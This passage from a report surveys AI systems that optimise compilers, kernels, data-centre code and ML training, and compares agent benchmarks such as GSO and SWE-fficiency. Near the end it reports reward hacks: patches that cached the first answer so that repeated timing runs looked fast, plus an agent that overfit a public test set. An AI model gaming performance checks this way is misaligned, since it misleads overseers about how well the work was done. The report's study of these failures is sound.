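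*MLGO* (Trofin, Lin and colleagues, 2021) replaced LLVM's inlining heuristic with a small neural network trained by trial and error to make programs smaller. The network only decides whether to inline a call. The existing compiler code still makes the change, so a bad decision can make a program larger or slower but not incorrect. This removes much of the risk of wrong answers that affected the searches in the previous section.

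*MLGO*, a later account of the same work by Qian and Trofin (2022), reports that the resulting programs were 3% to 7% smaller. A second network helped decide which values stay in the processor's registers, and let a set of large data-centre applications answer 0.3% to 1.5% more queries per second. Google has used both networks for years. In *ML Guided Optimizations*, Trofin lists Chrome on Android and the Fuchsia operating system among the users of the first, and Google Search and the Bigtable database among those of the second.

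The gain of 0.3% to 1.5% is for a whole application, while the 70% gain is only for sorting five numbers. To match the whole-application gain by improving the common routines alone, engineers would have to cut those routines' running time by about 1% to 5%.

In the newer approach, a language model writes the heuristic as ordinary code. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to edit the part of LLVM that decides what to inline. The model writes the rule but leaves its numbers open, such as the maximum size of a function that can be inlined, and a separate tuning program tries different values. For each new rule, Magellan rebuilds the compiler, uses it to build a large application, and measures the result.

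Magellan started from a rule that never inlined anything. After a day and a half, its rule made one of Google's search programs 5.23% smaller than LLVM's own heuristic did. With the tuning program, it passed 5% in about five hours. On more than ten other production programs, the average reduction was 8.79%, compared with 8.52% for the neural network already in use. The new rule has 143 lines of code and the human-written one has 2,115, although the latter also has to serve programs that need speed.

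Speed was much harder to improve. Chen and colleagues used LLVM's C++ compiler, clang, as the test program. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search stopped improving when clang was still 2.4% slower than with the human heuristic. Gemini 3 Pro, starting from the same empty rule, also failed to beat the human heuristic in about a week. The search beat it, by 0.61%, only when Gemini 3 Pro started from Gemini 2.5 Pro's best rule. On the register decision, the best rule was still 0.15% slower than the human heuristic.

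The gain was 0.61% on one program, after several long searches, over a heuristic that people had tuned for years. In an earlier talk, also called *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2025) had described the code as ready for production and said the method's limit was an open question. The result shows that the human heuristic was not the best possible, and that a better model can continue from a weaker one's work. But it doesn't suggest that a search can easily find large speedups in compilers.

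People can also use a coding agent to add something a compiler lacks. Willison (2025), in *llvm*, describes how Alex Gaynor, an engineer at Anthropic, noticed that LLVM missed a shortcut for division that rounds up. He used a verification tool to check that the shortcut preserved the program's behaviour, had Claude Code write the code from test cases, reviewed it carefully and submitted it. The maintainers asked for changes, then merged it. Any program where the shortcut applies can now benefit, though most will gain very little.

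### ECO and the inefficiencies that programs have in common

Google's ECO searches application code for common inefficiencies and corrects them wherever they occur. Lin, Maas and colleagues (*ECO*, 2025) searched decades of the company's code history for edits that had made something faster. They used about 55,000 of these edits to build a database of the inefficiencies and their fixes.

A typical entry involves a list whose final length the program doesn't state in advance. If the bank program adds a million balances to such a list one at a time, the list repeatedly outgrows its memory, and the program has to find a larger space and move everything there. Adding one line that states the final length at the start prevents this. Compilers and checking tools catch only the simplest cases, because someone has to work out the final length from the surrounding code.

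ECO uses a profiler that samples all of Google's running programs to find the more than ten million functions that use the most processor time. It then searches these for functions that resemble an entry in the database, and a language model writes the fix. Each change has to pass automatic tests and a review by the same model before it goes to the engineers who own the code. If they accept it, the profiler measures whether it helped.

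ECO has put more than 6,400 changes into production, and Google has reversed fewer than 0.5% of them. The changes affect about 25,000 lines, roughly four lines each. Lin and colleagues put the saving at several hundred thousand normalised cores, a unit based on the work that one core of a particular machine can do. They do not state the size of Google's fleet, so the percentage saved is unknown. For example, 300,000 cores would be 3% of a fleet with ten million cores, but 0.6% of a fleet with fifty million.

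This is the strongest evidence so far that small local changes can save a lot of computing. Lin and colleagues estimate that the language model would cost about $3,000 for 10,000 changes, or 30 cents each, not counting the engineers' time.

The success rate falls quickly as changes become less local. Engineers accepted about 40% of the fixes for growing lists and needless copies without any discussion, but only 5% of those for repeated lookups in maps, which are tables that store each value under a key. The map fixes usually restructure more code, and the model often changed what the program did in rare cases, for instance by adding an entry too early or assuming that an entry would stay at the same place in memory.

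A still harder fix is to replace a sorted container with an unsorted one, which is faster but safe only if no other code relies on the order. This is by far the largest category that Lin and colleagues list, and early models struggled with it. It also changes how the data is represented, like moving the bank's records into lists.

These evaluations used Gemini Pro 1.0, which is now very old. With newer models, ECO has begun to make changes across many files, which it could not do at first. But it has also fixed many simple cases, and the remaining ones are more complex and produce more false alarms. Gains from any fixed set of known mistakes will run out in this way, unless programmers and coding agents keep making new ones.

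ECO does not optimise shared libraries. When an application spends much of its time in a library routine, ECO attributes that time to the application's own function, because Lin and colleagues consider the libraries well optimised already. In the growing-list example, the program uses well-written list code inefficiently. A search confined to the common routines would miss this problem, so the 30% ceiling does not apply to ECO.

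### Tuning each program to its own work

Luu would go further and tune a program to how one user or company uses it. He estimates that the monetary cost of such tuning has fallen by a factor of about a thousand, which can make even a tricky 2% gain worth verifying.

His test case was ripgrep, a program that searches files for text matching a pattern. OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs it constantly on his computer, and about one search in a hundred takes nearly a minute or longer. He already had a pattern-matching engine that an agent had written. He asked an agent to make ripgrep start each search with its normal engine, translate the pattern into machine code in the background, and switch to the machine code when it was ready.

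A few very simple long searches ran two to four times as fast. The gain was about 7% on representative searches that the agent had not seen during development and where the translation should be used. In a separate experiment, an agent tuned the engine to Luu's own past searches, and the tuned engine was 2% faster than standard ripgrep on his later ones. Each experiment took him minutes to set up, and the agents were still finding improvements when he published the results.

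These are early figures from one laptop, and Luu calls the write-up non-rigorous. Such tuning can also fail to generalise. The agent first optimised the engine for a public set of tests, and on other searches the engine was more than ten times slower than the best ones. It improved only after Luu told the agent that he had a hidden set of tests and that the engine was doing badly on them.

Optimising programs individually could in theory save more than optimising shared code. A 7% saving in every program would be more than the 3% from a 10% cut in the common routines, though less than the 15% from halving them. It could also improve the many programs that are too small to justify an expert's time, which according to Lin and colleagues account for a large share of data-centre computing. But the 7% figure comes from some of the searches in one program, and nobody has shown that a typical program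 would gain as much. Luu also points out that the obvious way to speed up repeated searches is to build an index, so that the computer doesn't have to read every file. He could have an agent build that too, but it would be a redesign rather than a small optimisation.

The larger difference is in upkeep. When an AI system improves a library, one group of maintainers reviews and maintains the change for everybody, whereas tuning a thousand programs separately requires a thousand reviews. If a company tunes its own copy of a shared program, it must also carry over every later security fix and check that the tuning still helps when its workload changes. Trofin and colleagues wanted to avoid this kind of work when they designed MLGO. In their experience, settings tuned for one program did not transfer well to another, and frequent retraining would have stopped people from adopting the system.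 Magellan's inlining rule, by contrast, kept its advantage across four monthly versions of the search program without retuning.

Compilers can already tune a program to its workload with less upkeep. In profile-guided optimisation, developers record which parts of a program run most often, and the compiler uses the recording to decide what to optimise. When the workload changes, they make a new recording and rebuild without changing the source code. Magellan's 0.61% gain came on top of profile-guided optimisation, so some of what an agent could gain by tuning a program may already be available without the agent.

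Engineers also sometimes reject a change that they agree is correct and faster because it makes the code too complicated, according to Amir Yazdanbakhsh, one of ECO's developers, quoted in Janapa Reddi and Tschand's *Can AI Optimize Production Code?* People have to understand that code when something breaks. An agent that could explain and repair it would make the complexity less of a problem, but somebody would still have to check the repair.

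Suppose that a core costs roughly $200 a year and an engineer's time roughly $100 an hour. Cutting the running cost of a ten-core program by 7% saves $140 a year, which pays for less than an hour and a half of review. A 0.1% saving in a library whose users run a million cores is worth $200,000 a year. Tuning can be worthwhile for a program that runs on thousands of cores, or for one like Luu's, where a mistake harms only the person who asked for the change. For most small programs, it makes sense only if agents can also check the changes, which they did poorly in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

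## Optimising the code that trains and runs AI models

A 1% saving matters little in most programs, but it is worth a great deal in training a large language model, which can occupy thousands of chips for months. The training code feeds the model a batch of text, compares the model's predictions with the words that came next, adjusts its parameters (the numbers the model learns) and repeats. Running the finished model requires only the prediction step, but a popular service does that for millions of requests.

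The chips spend some of their time doing arithmetic, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, and some moving numbers between memory and the circuits that do the arithmetic. They also exchange results with other chips, because engineers split large models across many of them, and sit idle, for instance while they wait for a slower chip or for a program to load. A better kernel can reduce the time one chip spends on arithmetic and memory traffic, but it usually doesn't reduce the time spent exchanging results or sitting idle.

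*Sol-H3* (Li, Yu and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) gives timings for MiniMax-H3, an open model with 33 billion parameters that makes videos with sound. In one step on several data-centre chips, attention, the operation that relates each part of the video to the others, took 341 milliseconds. Communication between the chips took 52 milliseconds, and rearranging data for it took another 42. On a consumer graphics card, a request took 39.8 seconds, of which 13.6 went on processing the user's written prompt. The network that reads the prompt ran for only 0.5 seconds of that, so faster code for running it could have saved at most half a second. The other 13.1 seconds went on loading the network into memory and removing it again, because the card couldn't hold all the model's networks at once.

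Kernel gains can also disappear when a program does two things at once. NVIDIA partly credits its records in the June 2026 round of the MLPerf training benchmark to overlapping communication with computation, so that chips exchange one set of results while they calculate the next. If a step needs 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and 80 of communication, and the two overlap completely, the step takes 100 milliseconds. If an AI system then makes the arithmetic twice as fast, the step still takes 80 milliseconds, because the communication has to finish.

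### What AlphaEvolve saved at Google

The best-known result on production code is AlphaEvolve's work on a kernel that multiplies matrices (tables of numbers) during the training of Google's Gemini models. The kernel cuts each multiplication into tiles. If the tiles are too small, the chip fetches the same numbers repeatedly, and if they are too large, they don't fit in its fastest memory. Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing the tile size, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better one. It timed each candidate on Google's chips using half of the matrix shapes that real users needed, and the team kept the other half for testing.

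Novikov and colleagues report that the new rule made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If 23% faster means a speedup of 1.23x, these two figures reveal how much of the training time the kernel took:

share of training time × (1 − 1/1.23) = 1%

share of training time = 1% / 0.187 = 5.3%

Making the kernel twice as fast would therefore have saved 2.7% of the training time, and reducing its time to zero would have saved 5.3%. These estimates are rough because the 1% is rounded. If the true saving was between 0.5% and 1.5%, the kernel's share of the training time was between about 3% and 8%.

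Google would have to speed up many other parts of training to gain much more. If AlphaEvolve made every part 1.23 times as fast, training would take 19% less time, but that would require about nineteen such speedups, each on a part as large as this kernel. Some of those parts would be communication or waiting, which a tiling rule can't improve. Still, cutting 1% from a 100-day run frees every chip for a day, and the search took days, while engineers had needed weeks or months.

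AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, by up to 32.5%. It did this by editing code that Google's compiler had already optimised, in a form that people rarely edit by hand. It also made the code that prepares the kernel's inputs and processes its outputs 15% faster, so the combined speedup must be between 1.15x and 1.33x. Human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. The work covered one configuration of one model, and one can't calculate the total saving without knowing attention's share of that model's running time.

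AlphaEvolve's third gain came from idle capacity. A machine in a data centre may run out of memory while half of its processor is free, and no new job can then use that half. Google's scheduler, Borg, gives each machine that could take a job a score and picks the highest. AlphaEvolve found this scoring rule:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor time that the job needs, and m is the share of its free memory. A job that needs half of each scores −3. One that needs 80% of the processor time and 20% of the memory scores lower, at −5.25, because it would leave the machine with plenty of free memory but little free processor time. The rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average, and by May 2025 it had been in use for more than a year. It has four terms and can't cause an error, since Borg has already checked that each machine can run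 the job.

Google has not since published a larger figure for Gemini. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, December 2025) repeated the 23% and 1% figures. In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips, and that in two days it had found better rules for what to keep in a cache, work that had previously taken people months. Customers achieved larger speedups. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, trained and ran its models of the forces between atoms about four times as fast. Google didn't describe the code that either company started from. Klarna's model also became better, so the changes did more than speed up the same calculation.

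### The roofline limit

However well someone writes a kernel, the chip can do only so many operations per second, and its memory can deliver only so many bytes per second. Even if the two overlap perfectly, the kernel has to wait for the slower one:

shortest time = the larger of (operations / arithmetic rate) and (bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

Engineers call this the roofline model because a graph of the highest possible speed against operations per byte slopes upwards and then goes flat, like one side of a roof.

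MiniMax-H3 has a module that adjusts each of the network's 50 blocks to the current step of making the video. For one block, the chip reads 260 million parameters, or 520 megabytes at two bytes each, and produces nine rows of output. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per row, which makes about 4.7 billion operations. A current data-centre GPU can do roughly 2,000 trillion operations and read 8 trillion bytes per second, so the arithmetic takes 2.3 microseconds and the reading takes 65. The fastest possible kernel would therefore take 65 microseconds and use less than 4% of the chip's arithmetic rate.

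Some changes move this limit:

| Version | Time for reading (µs) | Time for arithmetic (µs) | Shortest possible time (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65 | 2.3 | 65 |
| One byte per parameter, with arithmetic twice as fast | 32.5 | 1.2 | 32.5 |
| Memory twice as fast | 32.5 | 2.3 | 32.5 |
| 250 rows of output at once | 65 | 65 | 65, for 28 times the work |
| Reading the answer from a stored table | under 0.1 | 0 | under 0.1 |

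Li and colleagues did what the last row describes. The module's output depends only on the step number, and all the steps are known before the program starts, so they calculated every output once and replaced 26 gigabytes of parameters with a table of about 1.5 gigabytes. This small algorithmic change removed a limit that no rewrite of the kernel could have overcome. On the chip in the example, however, it would save only about 0.16 seconds per video, whereas the original model takes 130 seconds on one of NVIDIA's data-centre chips. The change mattered more on a desktop machine, where freeing about 24 gigabytes helped all the networks fit in memory.

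Large matrix multiplications are instead limited by the speed of arithmetic. Multiplying two square tables with 8,192 rows each takes 1.1 trillion operations but moves only about 0.4 gigabytes. On the same chip, the arithmetic would take 550 microseconds, while reading and writing the data would take 50 microseconds. Faster memory wouldn't help, but a number format that doubled the arithmetic rate would halve the time. Such formats round more coarsely, so the output changes slightly. Li and colleagues used 8-bit numbers in most of the network's blocks but kept 16-bit numbers in the first and last few blocks and in several other parts.

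A kernel change can also move the limit by merging operations, which engineers call fusion. When one kernel writes a table to memory and the next reads it back, both spend time moving data. One such table in MiniMax-H3 has 9,562 rows and 5,376 columns and takes up about 103 megabytes, so writing and rereading it would take the example chip about 26 microseconds. A single kernel that combines the two kernels' operations avoids this delay by keeping the numbers in registers.

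Companies seldom publish how close their training runs come to their chips' peak arithmetic rate. Meta reported in 2024 that its chips reached 38% to 43% of that rate while training the largest Llama 3 model. At 40%, perfect code would do the same arithmetic 2.5 times as fast. Better kernels alone would have gained less than that, because part of the gap was communication and waiting. To train more than 2.5 times as fast, a company would have to change the number format, the algorithm or the chips.

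Individual kernels can have more room for improvement. On two leaderboards, the kernels from Amazon's thousand-agent search still ran at less than half the estimated top speed.

### From 3x to 52x on Anthropic's test

Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to the company's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

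If the original code took 100 seconds, the person's version would take 25, Opus 4's about 33 and Mythos Preview's about 1.9. By Amdahl's law, a 52x speedup is possible only if the model can speed up code that accounts for at least 98% of the running time. AlphaEvolve's work on the Gemini kernel could affect about 5.3% of the running time. Claude could also rewrite the whole training program, whereas AlphaEvolve could change only the rule for choosing tiles.

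The baselines were very different too. Google's experts had already tuned their kernel for production. Anthropic warns in a footnote that the size of its multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that nobody should read it as a speedup of real training. Slow starting code makes large multiples easy, as in the FastCode example. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, by Prime Intellect, a company that trains open AI models, describes Anthropic's test as optimising a model on a CPU node, a machine with ordinary processors, so there is no communication between thousands of chips to limit the gain.

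A program that runs at 1% of its chip's peak speed could in principle become 52 times as fast, but one that already runs at 40% couldn't without doing a different calculation. The 52x and 1% results are therefore compatible, and neither is a good guide to how the system that achieved it would have done on the other task.

The test measures the change between models, which is large, because the starting code and the checks stayed the same. The starting code can't have been trivially bad, or a skilled person would have passed a 4x speedup sooner. But the comparison with people covers a single working day, so it is weak evidence of what an expert would reach in a month. Giving Mythos Preview the tuned Gemini code, where the easy gains are gone, would be more informative.

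### Recursive's results on well-tuned code

Public competitions come closer to that test because many people have already improved the baseline. *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), from the start-up Recursive, reports results from three of them. Recursive's system proposes an idea, programs it, runs an experiment and uses the result to choose what to try next. It pursues many lines of research at once.

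In the NanoGPT speedrun, competitors train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible. People had been improving the program for two years when Recursive's system cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.5, a 2.8% reduction (a 1.03x speedup). Amazon, which sells Recursive computing power, described this as beating a two-year human leaderboard record.

Other agents made similarly small gains on a different track of the speedrun, which counts training steps and allows changes mainly to the optimiser, the part of the program that adjusts the parameters. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Codex and Claude Code made about 10,000 runs in two weeks, using about 14,000 hours on NVIDIA's H200 chips. The record fell by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. This is still progress since 2025, when *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* found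 that agents struggled to reproduce improvements people had already made in the speedrun, even with hints.

Recursive's second competition, NanoChat autoresearch, fixes training time at five minutes on one GPU and scores how well the resulting model predicts text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. The best entry from a community of people and their agents scored 0.9372 after Recursive removed some minor reward hacks from it. Recursive's system scored 0.9109. The community's best entry also needed about 1.3 times as much training time as Recursive's system to match the quality of Karpathy's original overnight run.

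The system had started from the same program as the community. When Recursive gave it a much more basic program, it improved the score from 1.059 to 0.9344, which beat the community's result but not the system's own result from the better program. Better starting code therefore helped, even though the system could change nearly everything. Recursive acknowledges that its models may already have known the public techniques, so this doesn't prove that they would have invented them. The best programs combined changes to the network, the optimiser, the compiler settings and more. Most of these changes alter what the model learns, so they aren't local optimisations in the sense used here.

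Recursive averaged 0.754 over 235 kernels on SOL-ExecBench, the NVIDIA benchmark that the Amazon team also used. The previous best system averaged 0.699. A score of 1.0 represents the estimated best possible performance, so Recursive closed 18% of the gap between the previous best score and that limit.

Progress on this benchmark has been quick. *WarpSpeed approaches Speed of Light on Blackwell* (2026), a vendor's account of its own system, claimed an average speedup of 2.24x over the baseline in May, after one day of search. Amazon's team reached 4.40x by November, though it covered 209 of the problems and may have used a different kind of average. The benchmark was new in 2026, and its baselines, unlike the speedrun's, had not been through years of competition. Agents still find speedups of 2x or 4x in kernels of this kind, compared with 2% or 3% in programs that many people have already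 worked on.

### Faster video with the output held fixed

A company has more freedom when optimising how a finished model runs, because it can change what the model calculates as long as users like the result. This makes reported speedups hard to interpret. Li and colleagues claim speedups of about 13x to 31x for their version of MiniMax-H3, but most of the gain comes from doing less computation.

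The original model makes a video by starting from noise and cleaning it up in 49 steps. On NVIDIA's GB200 chips, the fast version takes four steps, made possible by an adapter (a small set of extra parameters). If every step took the same time and nothing else took any, this alone would give a 12.25x speedup. The measured speedups for a five-second video were 13.71x on one chip and 12.73x on eight. The other optimisations, including using lower-precision numbers and skipping some of the attention computation, may have added more than this comparison suggests, since some of the running time doesn't depend on the number of steps. The speedups of 22x to 31x come from another version that also makes its first draft with a quarter of the pixels, then uses a different model to add detail.

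Li and colleagues separate such changes from those that keep the output the same. In their clearest example, the adapter normally runs alongside the main network and the program adds the two results, which takes extra time. A common shortcut merges the adapter's parameters into the network's, but the adapter's adjustments are so small that rounding often erases them. In the six parts the researchers inspected, rounding erased between 86% and 94% of the adjustments.

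For a 15-second scene in which a girl meets a sneezing dinosaur, merging gave the girl a different hairstyle and changed the look of the dinosaur. The alternative was to keep the adapter separate and fuse the addition into the next kernel:

| Method | Seconds | Same output as the separate adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter kept separate | 26.28 | Yes |
| Adapter kept separate, addition fused | 25.59 | Yes, on all tested videos |
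| Adapter merged | 24.79 | No |

The fused version produced the same output as the slow one, byte for byte, on three test videos and saved 2.64%. This is the kind of gain that remains when the task stays fixed and the surrounding code is already fast. It is only one of the output-preserving changes, so 2.64% isn't the search's total contribution.

An automated loop searched for the kernel fusions and data layouts, timed them and checked their results. Li and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement, but the loop improves the code of a video model, and nothing in their account suggests that this improves the loop itself. People designed the two-stage process and the network that connects the two models. The researchers conclude that such architectural design needs an intuition that their loop currently can't provide.

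That conclusion goes further than their experiment supports. They had forbidden the loop to change the number of steps or anything else about what the model calculates, because without such a rule agents might speed up the program by quietly making the task easier. The loop therefore could not have proposed a two-stage process. The result shows a sensible division of labour, but it gives almost no evidence on whether an agent could have designed that process.

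### Do agents replace machine-learning compilers?

Choosing fusions and data layouts is traditionally the job of a machine-learning compiler, which turns a model written in a library such as PyTorch into fast code for a particular chip. If agents can do this better, the compiler may seem unnecessary. *Make this forward pass as fast as possible* (Barber, 2026) describes how compiler developers are responding to this possibility. Barber works at Meta, which develops such tools.

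The developers of TVM, an open-source compiler, want to keep a small shared core. Compilers translate a program into an intermediate representation, a notation between the source code and the chip's instructions. TVM's developers argue that without a shared core, agents would have to spend time and money rebuilding this machinery for every kernel. They have also defined their notation in Lean, a language for checking proofs, and built tools that look for errors in how kernels use memory. They can imagine a future compiler that mainly helps agents understand and verify programs and no longer compiles anything.

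The cloud company Together found that such a notation can limit what agents achieve. With direct access to the source code, its agents spent about 20% of their time reading it but reached higher speeds. Even an extended version of the notation in PyTorch's compiler couldn't express some of the optimisations they found. Together still narrows the search before agents start their expensive work, first using a formula to estimate how fast each way of dividing the model among chips would be, then taking measurements to shorten the list.

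Other kinds of help made Together's agents worse. A library of background knowledge lowered the speedup by 25% to 31% for the same search time. Agents did less well with strategies written by experts than with an instruction simply to make the model as fast as possible. Agents given research and logging tools made by engineers spent up to 43% of their tool calls on understanding the system. Barber thinks these findings may soon be out of date, because the best way to support agents changes as the agents improve.

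So neither side has given up on tools for checking programs and narrowing the search. Agents seem most likely to replace the built-in rules a compiler uses to decide how to optimise. OpenAI has begun to remove some of these from Triton, a language and compiler for GPU kernels. Triton used to replace a multiplication followed by an addition with a single combined instruction, which is faster but rounds differently. Rules like this make the search harder because a small edit can trigger or prevent them, changing the speed for reasons that aren't visible in the code. OpenAI removed the rule and had Codex write the combined instruction into OpenAI's kernels wherever they had relied on the rule.

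Other companies' kernels lost the optimisation too, and Barber describes some hurried searches through code once people noticed. A rule in a compiler speeds up every program it compiles, including those whose owners don't know the rule exists. If the rules move into individual kernels, the gains will go mainly to those who can afford to run agents on their own code.

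## Optimising and redesigning whole programs

An agent can rewrite a kernel without understanding the program around it. To speed up a whole program, it first has to find out which code takes the most time, and the fix may involve many files. Researchers have tested agents on this task with libraries and complete applications. The evidence on redesign, which changes the parts of a program and the links between them, comes from a few individual projects.

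### Scoring an agent against an expert

Each task in *GSO* (2025) starts from a change in an open-source project's history in which an expert made a library faster. The agent receives the code from before that change and a script that uses the slow operation, and has to make the script run faster without changing what the library does. The prompt, reproduced in Epoch AI's *GSO*, also tells the agent not to tune the code to that one script. Hidden tests then time the operation in other uses, and the agent passes if its version is correct and achieves at least 95% of the expert's speedup.

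Suppose an operation took 100 seconds and the expert cut that to 40, a 2.5x speedup. The agent needs a speedup of at least 2.375x, so its version has to finish in at most about 42 seconds. A version that takes 50 seconds scores nothing, even though it is twice as fast as the original.

SWE-fficiency gives partial credit. It divides the agent's speedup by the expert's, so the 50-second version would score 2/2.5, or 0.8. An incorrect version counts as no speedup at all. The benchmark then combines the tasks with a harmonic mean:

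overall score = number of tasks / sum of (1 / score on each task)

This average weights very low scores heavily. If an agent matches the expert on nine tasks but breaks the program on a tenth, where the expert achieved a 100x speedup, it gets nine scores of 1 and one of 0.01. Its overall score is then 10 / (9 + 100), or about 0.09.

A third benchmark, SWE-Perf, times the tests that projects already had, most of which programmers wrote to check correctness. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, reran the experts' changes from all three benchmarks on four kinds of cloud machine, three times each. They counted how many tasks still met the benchmark's own rules every time. The table sets their counts beside the first results, as Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, summarise them:

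| Benchmark | Tasks | First results for agents (2025) | Tasks that stayed valid on every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | Matched the expert on under 5% of tasks | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | Far behind the experts | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | Under 0.23 of the expert's speedup | 411 |

SWE-Perf did so badly because the median expert change made its tests only 0.03% faster, which timing noise easily hides. Its scores therefore provide little evidence about agents.

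Agents improved quickly on GSO. By the end of April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 matched the expert on 41% of the tasks and GPT-5.2 on 27%, compared with 4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. Scores on SWE-fficiency seem much worse. Opus 4.6 scored 0.155 and the older Opus 4.5 scored 0.225. In June, MiniMax reported 0.348 for its model M3, a figure that nobody else had verified.

Opus 4.6 typically did about as well as the expert, but a few severe failures pulled its overall score down to 0.155. It beat the expert on 258 of the 498 tasks, and its median score was 1.006. The overall score is a harmonic mean, which gives the most weight to the lowest scores. Chen and colleagues found that the ten worst tasks carried between 59% and 83% of the weight in each agent's result. When they limited how much any one task could lower the score, Opus 4.6's score rose to 0.952.

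They also took the best result from ten public submissions for each of the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks that were still valid. At least one agent matched or beat the expert on 384 of them. This overstates what a user would get, since nobody knows in advance which agent will do best. On the other 66 tasks, the best agent typically reached 85% to 88% of the expert's speedup. The expert had improved the algorithm in 31 of those tasks, and the best agent had made the same kind of change in 21 of them. Agents often had a useful idea but didn't develop it far enough.

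*SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026) found a much wider gap. It collected 102 expert changes to three Python libraries (pandas, scikit-learn and xarray) and reported an average speedup of 15.5x. The experts measurably changed running time on 93% of the tasks, while the three agents tested, which used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, did so on 15% to 18%.

GSO also has 102 tasks, by coincidence. Its ten repositories include NumPy and Pydantic, which SWE-Opt doesn't use. About 60% of its tasks need edits in languages other than Python, according to GSO's website. Both benchmarks include pandas, so they could share some changes.

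The 15.5x is a mean, which a few enormous speedups can dominate. Nine tasks at 1x and one at 150x would average 15.9x. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a median expert speedup of only 2.43x on GSO. In SWE-Opt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 25.3x on the 15 tasks where it had a measurable effect, which is more than the experts averaged, but this too is due to a few cases. The share of tasks improved is therefore a better comparison. It still favours the experts heavily, but the agents had at most 50 steps, never saw the performance tests, and had to reduce memory use as well as running time.

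### Is the model or the scaffold at fault?

An agent may miss an improvement because the model cannot find it or because the scaffold did not give it the right information. Deng and colleagues studied this on GSO and a random sample of 100 SWE-fficiency tasks. They found that agents often miss the real bottleneck, stop after their first success, and test too little. To address these failures, their scaffold, PerfAgent, gives the agent a summary of where the program spends its time, sends it back for up to five attempts, and runs the project's own tests that the agent's changes could affect.

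The table gives the share of tasks on which GPT-5.1 came within 5% of the expert's speedup, not counting detected reward hacks:

| Scaffold | GSO | SWE-fficiency sample |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, a general-purpose scaffold | 19.6% | 26% |
| Up to five attempts, with the speed reported after each | 29.4% | 46% |
| The same, with tests | 20.6% | 46% |
| The same, with a profile but no tests | 34.4% | 57% |
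| PerfAgent, with both | 39.2% | 74% |

In one NumPy task, an agent using OpenHands missed the main bottleneck. The operation replaces text in every element of an array, and it spent about 80% of its time creating a temporary object for each element. This happens in C code, which Python's built-in profiler can't measure. With OpenHands, the agent stopped at the first shortcut it found. PerfAgent uses a profiler that measures C code. With it, the agent's first two attempts added shortcuts for simple cases and reached speedups of 1.40x and 2.36x. The profile still showed the temporary objects, so on the third attempt the agent wrote a dedicated C routine and reached 5.56x. The fourth attempt removed a repeated length calculation and reached 5.87x.

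GPT-5.1 could evidently write the C routine, but it was poor at recognising that the program needed one. When the researchers only explained in the prompt how to use the same profiler, the agent matched the expert on 16.7% of GSO tasks, although it reached 44% on the SWE-fficiency sample. The failure therefore comes partly from the model, and the scaffold can compensate for it.

Stopping early looks more like a fault of the scaffold, because sending the agent back with only a measured speed already helped a lot. Extra tries alone don't explain the benefit. Deng and colleagues also ran OpenHands five times on each GSO task and used the hidden tests to pick the best result. This matched the expert on 26.5% of tasks at $11.01 per task, while PerfAgent reached 39.2% at $2.88.

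On GSO, adding the tests to the simple loop made more of the programs correct but cut the share that matched the expert from 29.4% to 20.6%. Once the agent also had a profile, the tests helped. According to the researchers, a profile leads the agent to attempt more ambitious changes, and the tests then catch the mistakes in them. A scaffold can only run tests that the project already has.

A good scaffold helps a weak model less. PerfAgent raised the open model Kimi-K2's GSO score only from 3.9% to 5.9%. A stronger model also needs less help from the scaffold. Opus 4.6 scored 41% in OpenHands, close to the 44% that GPT-5.1 scored in PerfAgent before the researchers removed reward hacks. A better scaffold or the next models could therefore overcome much of what looked like a limit in 2025. Cui and colleagues add that changing the agent framework can alter which tasks a model does well on,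 even when its average score hardly changes.

In SWE-Opt, Sarıkayak and colleagues conclude that their agents reason poorly about performance, because exploring the repository gave them more correct programs but few faster ones. But the agents had no profiling data, and nobody told them how fast their programs ran and asked them to try again. GPT-5.1 had the same trouble in OpenHands and did much better in PerfAgent.

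Feedback can also encourage cheating. SWE-fficiency runs each workload repeatedly. When an early version of the loop reported the average time, 18 of the 62 patches that appeared to match the expert were reward hacks. Most stored the first answer and returned it on later runs. When Deng and colleagues timed only the first run, the number of hacks fell to three. The benchmark's detector had missed this trick, so some of Opus 4.6's 258 wins over the expert may not be real.

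### Complete applications

Repository benchmarks identify the slow operation for the agent. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead gives agents a complete scientific program and eight hours to make it faster. The 32 programs come from supercomputing competitions and include simulations of molecules and of air flowing over a wing. The benchmark has no expert change for agents to match. The score is the average share of running time saved, and an incorrect program scores zero. The timing covers the whole job apart from setup and building, so Amdahl's law applies.

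| Agent's model | Running time saved | Average speedup | Programs made at least 2x as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.4% | 3.83x | 23 of 32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.4% | 3.94x | 22 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49.2% | 2.42x | 16 |
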